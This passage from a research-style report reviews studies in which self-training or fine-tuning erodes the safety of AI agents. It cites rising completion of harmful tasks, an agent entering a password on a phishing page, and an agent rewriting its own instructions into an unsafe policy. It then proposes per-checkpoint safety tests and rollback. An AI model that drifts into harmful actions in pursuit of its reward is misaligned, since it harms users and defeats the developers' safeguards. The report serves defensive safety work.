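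One of its smaller experiments is closer to filtering. The researchers collected every correct solution from an Absolute-Zero run and fine-tuned the original Qwen2.5-7B Coder on them. The safe rate fell from 70.5% to 52.3%, even though the data contained only ordinary coding problems. After reinforcement learning, it was 63.5%. This is the most worrying result for filtering loops, but it comes from a single run on single-answer problems, and the researchers trained the model once on a large collection instead of sampling new attempts each round.

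Ordinary fine-tuning can cause similar losses. Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned several models on demonstrations of harmless agent tasks, then gave them both harmless and harmful tasks.

| Model and type of task | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | 2% → 22% | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, web | 3% → 7% | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% |
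| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 51% → 84% | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 41% → 70% | 30% → 42% | 40% → 37% |

The Qwen model refused more often after training but completed four times as many harmful tasks, probably because it had become better at using websites. Greater skill may also explain part of SEAgent's result, since its success rate on code-editor tasks rose from 13.0% to 40.5%. Developers therefore need to record refusals and harmful completions separately.

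### Does training on a model's own attempts protect it?

In Shenfeld and colleagues' chemistry experiment, training a model on its own correct answers did little harm to its other abilities. Across their language-model experiments, the trained model's KL divergence from the original, measured on the new task, explained about 71% of the variation in forgetting. They tested knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and coding, but not refusals.

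Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) included two safety tests among their measures of forgetting in *Retaining by Doing*, and found that forgetting depends on the age of the training data as well as its source. They sampled five answers per question from the original model, kept the correct ones and trained on them for two passes. After training on general-knowledge questions, Llama 3.2 1B scored an average of 34.6 points lower on the other tests. Training on a larger model's correct answers lowered the average by 28.9 points, and GRPO lowered it by only 0.3. When the training task was instruction following, the model's own answers lowered the average much less than the larger model's (6.9 points against 26.2), but still more than GRPO (1.6).

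Fine-tuning caused little or no forgetting when the researchers sampled new answers before each pass. This favours short rounds with fresh attempts over many passes through an old batch.

Chen and colleagues also found that fine-tuning the original model on answers collected during a GRPO run caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself. Shao and colleagues did something very similar with the Absolute-Zero solutions and saw an 18-point fall in safety. The two studies used different models, training settings and measurements. Chen and colleagues report an average over several abilities, which could hide a large loss of safety behaviour.

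Reinforcement learning doesn't always weaken safety either. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5 models trained on mathematics or coding with automatically checked rewards. On five sets of harmful prompts, the models stayed as safe as before or became safer. Absolute-Zero also learned from automatically checked rewards, so such rewards alone cannot explain its decline. The tests covered responses to prompts, not actions in an environment, so an agent could pass all five and still enter a password on a phishing page.

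### Safety over several rounds

Most of the 2026 studies that follow agents through repeated self-improvement leave the model's weights unchanged. *SEABench* (2026) counted 1,105 safety failures in 3,435 attempts (32%) by agents that had updated themselves, and 833 in the same number of attempts (24%) by agents that had not. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that even records of harmless tasks could turn a safe response into an unsafe one, because they encouraged the agent to act.

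In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), an agent revised its own written instructions using only its reward as feedback. In a simple boat-racing game, it went from the best safe policy to the worst possible one in two rounds. Its visible reward also fell, so the cause was partly poor reasoning about the game. In another game, the same procedure made the agent safer.

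A loop that does change the weights can improve safety if its gate measures safety. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) generates repaired versions of an agent's failures and trains the agent on those that pass a verifier. The paper tests Qwen3-8B after every round on unseen tasks that contain harmful requests or attacks hidden in the material the agent reads, and reports continued improvement. None of these experiments tracks safety round by round in an agent trained only on task successes. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) treats whether any loop can preserve safety across cycles without human input as an open question.

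### A safety test for every checkpoint

Developers should prepare the safety test, like the stopping rule, before the first round.

1. Collect harmful chat requests, harmful agent tasks, and ordinary tasks with hazards such as phishing pages or instructions hidden in a document. Add harmless tasks that look suspicious, to detect excessive refusal.
2. Keep all of these out of training, and set aside a second set for confirmation.
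3. Test the original model, recording refusals, harmful actions attempted and harmful actions completed.
4. Set a limit for each type of test, such as a fall of 3 percentage points in the safe rate.
5. Run the same test on every saved checkpoint, with the same prompts, tools and sampling settings.
6. Compare each checkpoint with the original model. If developers compare it only with the previous round, four successive falls of 2 points would all pass a 3-point limit.

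The size of the test set depends on the smallest fall that developers want to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the safe rates before and after training, the number of prompts for each model is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size (80% power). Detecting a fall from 95% to 90% therefore requires 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 prompts per checkpoint.

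| Safe rate before | Safe rate after | Prompts per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | about 140 |
| 95% | 90% | about 430 |
| 95% | 93% | about 2,200 |
| 70% | 65% | about 1,370 |

The formula treats the two sets of results as independent. Giving both models the same prompts and comparing them prompt by prompt, as Cho and colleagues do, usually requires fewer prompts. If 6% of prompts change from safe to unsafe and 1% change the other way, about 220 are enough. Each type of test needs its own sample, because 30 agent tasks would show very little about safety on agent tasks, even alongside 400 chat prompts.

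With 430 prompts and a starting rate of 95%, a 3-point limit would catch a true 5-point fall about 87% of the time. It would also reject about 2% of checkpoints whose safety had not changed. Over ten checkpoints, the chance of at least one false alarm is up to 20%, so developers should retest a rejected checkpoint on the second set before acting on the result.

### Correcting the gate and adding safety data

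The most direct fix for the phishing example is to change the gate so that it rejects any attempt that enters the password on the fake page and accepts one that stops and warns the user. Including a fixed share of such tasks in every round gives the agent successful examples of caution in the same format as its other work.

The evidence for adding safety examples after self-training is weaker. Shao and colleagues trained one Absolute-Zero model on 1,000 pairs of safer and less safe responses. Its HarmBench score had fallen from 64.0% to 59.5% during self-training, and rose to 62.8% after this extra training. Out of 400 prompts, that is an improvement of 13 and a remaining gap of five. Shao and colleagues conclude that the repair was only partial, but the experiment is too small to show whether it worked.

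*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that too many safety examples made models refuse harmless requests. Hahm and colleagues saw the same problem when they forced a fine-tuned Llama agent to begin its responses with "I can't". The agent refused every harmful web task, but its success rate on harmless ones fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. They got better results by searching automatically for opening phrases that preserved both safety and performance, which requires no further training.

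General data is a less reliable substitute. *CapTrack* (2026) compared training on legal material with training on a broad collection of instructions and found that the broad collection did not consistently reduce forgetting. It preserved some abilities better and others worse, so developers who mix in general data still need to test safety separately.

### Anchors and rollback

Cho and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with a KL anchor leaves the average safety of responses unchanged if safety and success are statistically independent. At the optimum, training multiplies the original probability of each line of reasoning by exp(g/β), where g is its chance of success and β is the strength of the anchor. Independence is plausible for mathematics problems because safe and unsafe responses seldom differ in their chance of being correct.

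It fails in the phishing example, where the agent succeeds only by doing something unsafe. If it stops safely in 60% of attempts at first, the share after training is

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 · exp(1/β))

With β = 1, this is 36%. With β = 0.05, the value Chen and colleagues used, it is practically zero. Cho and colleagues also give a worst-case bound for tasks where independence fails, but here that bound is more than 100 percentage points, so it doesn't rule out any change.

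In experiments, the anchor has done little to prevent forgetting in general. Chen and colleagues found that models trained with GRPO forgot about equally little with and without it, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. An anchor computed only on training tasks also doesn't directly limit how the model answers harmful requests outside those tasks. Developers could include such requests when computing the anchor, but these studies didn't test that.

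Rollback restores the earlier weights exactly, so it is the surest way to recover lost safety behaviour, provided the tests detect the loss. Shao and colleagues recommend keeping checkpoints with known safety results and testing the rollback procedure in advance, though they did not evaluate this experimentally. Frequent checkpoints help because, when safety declines gradually, an earlier model may have most of the new skill and still be acceptably safe. Developers also need to correct the gate or data that caused the loss before the next round.
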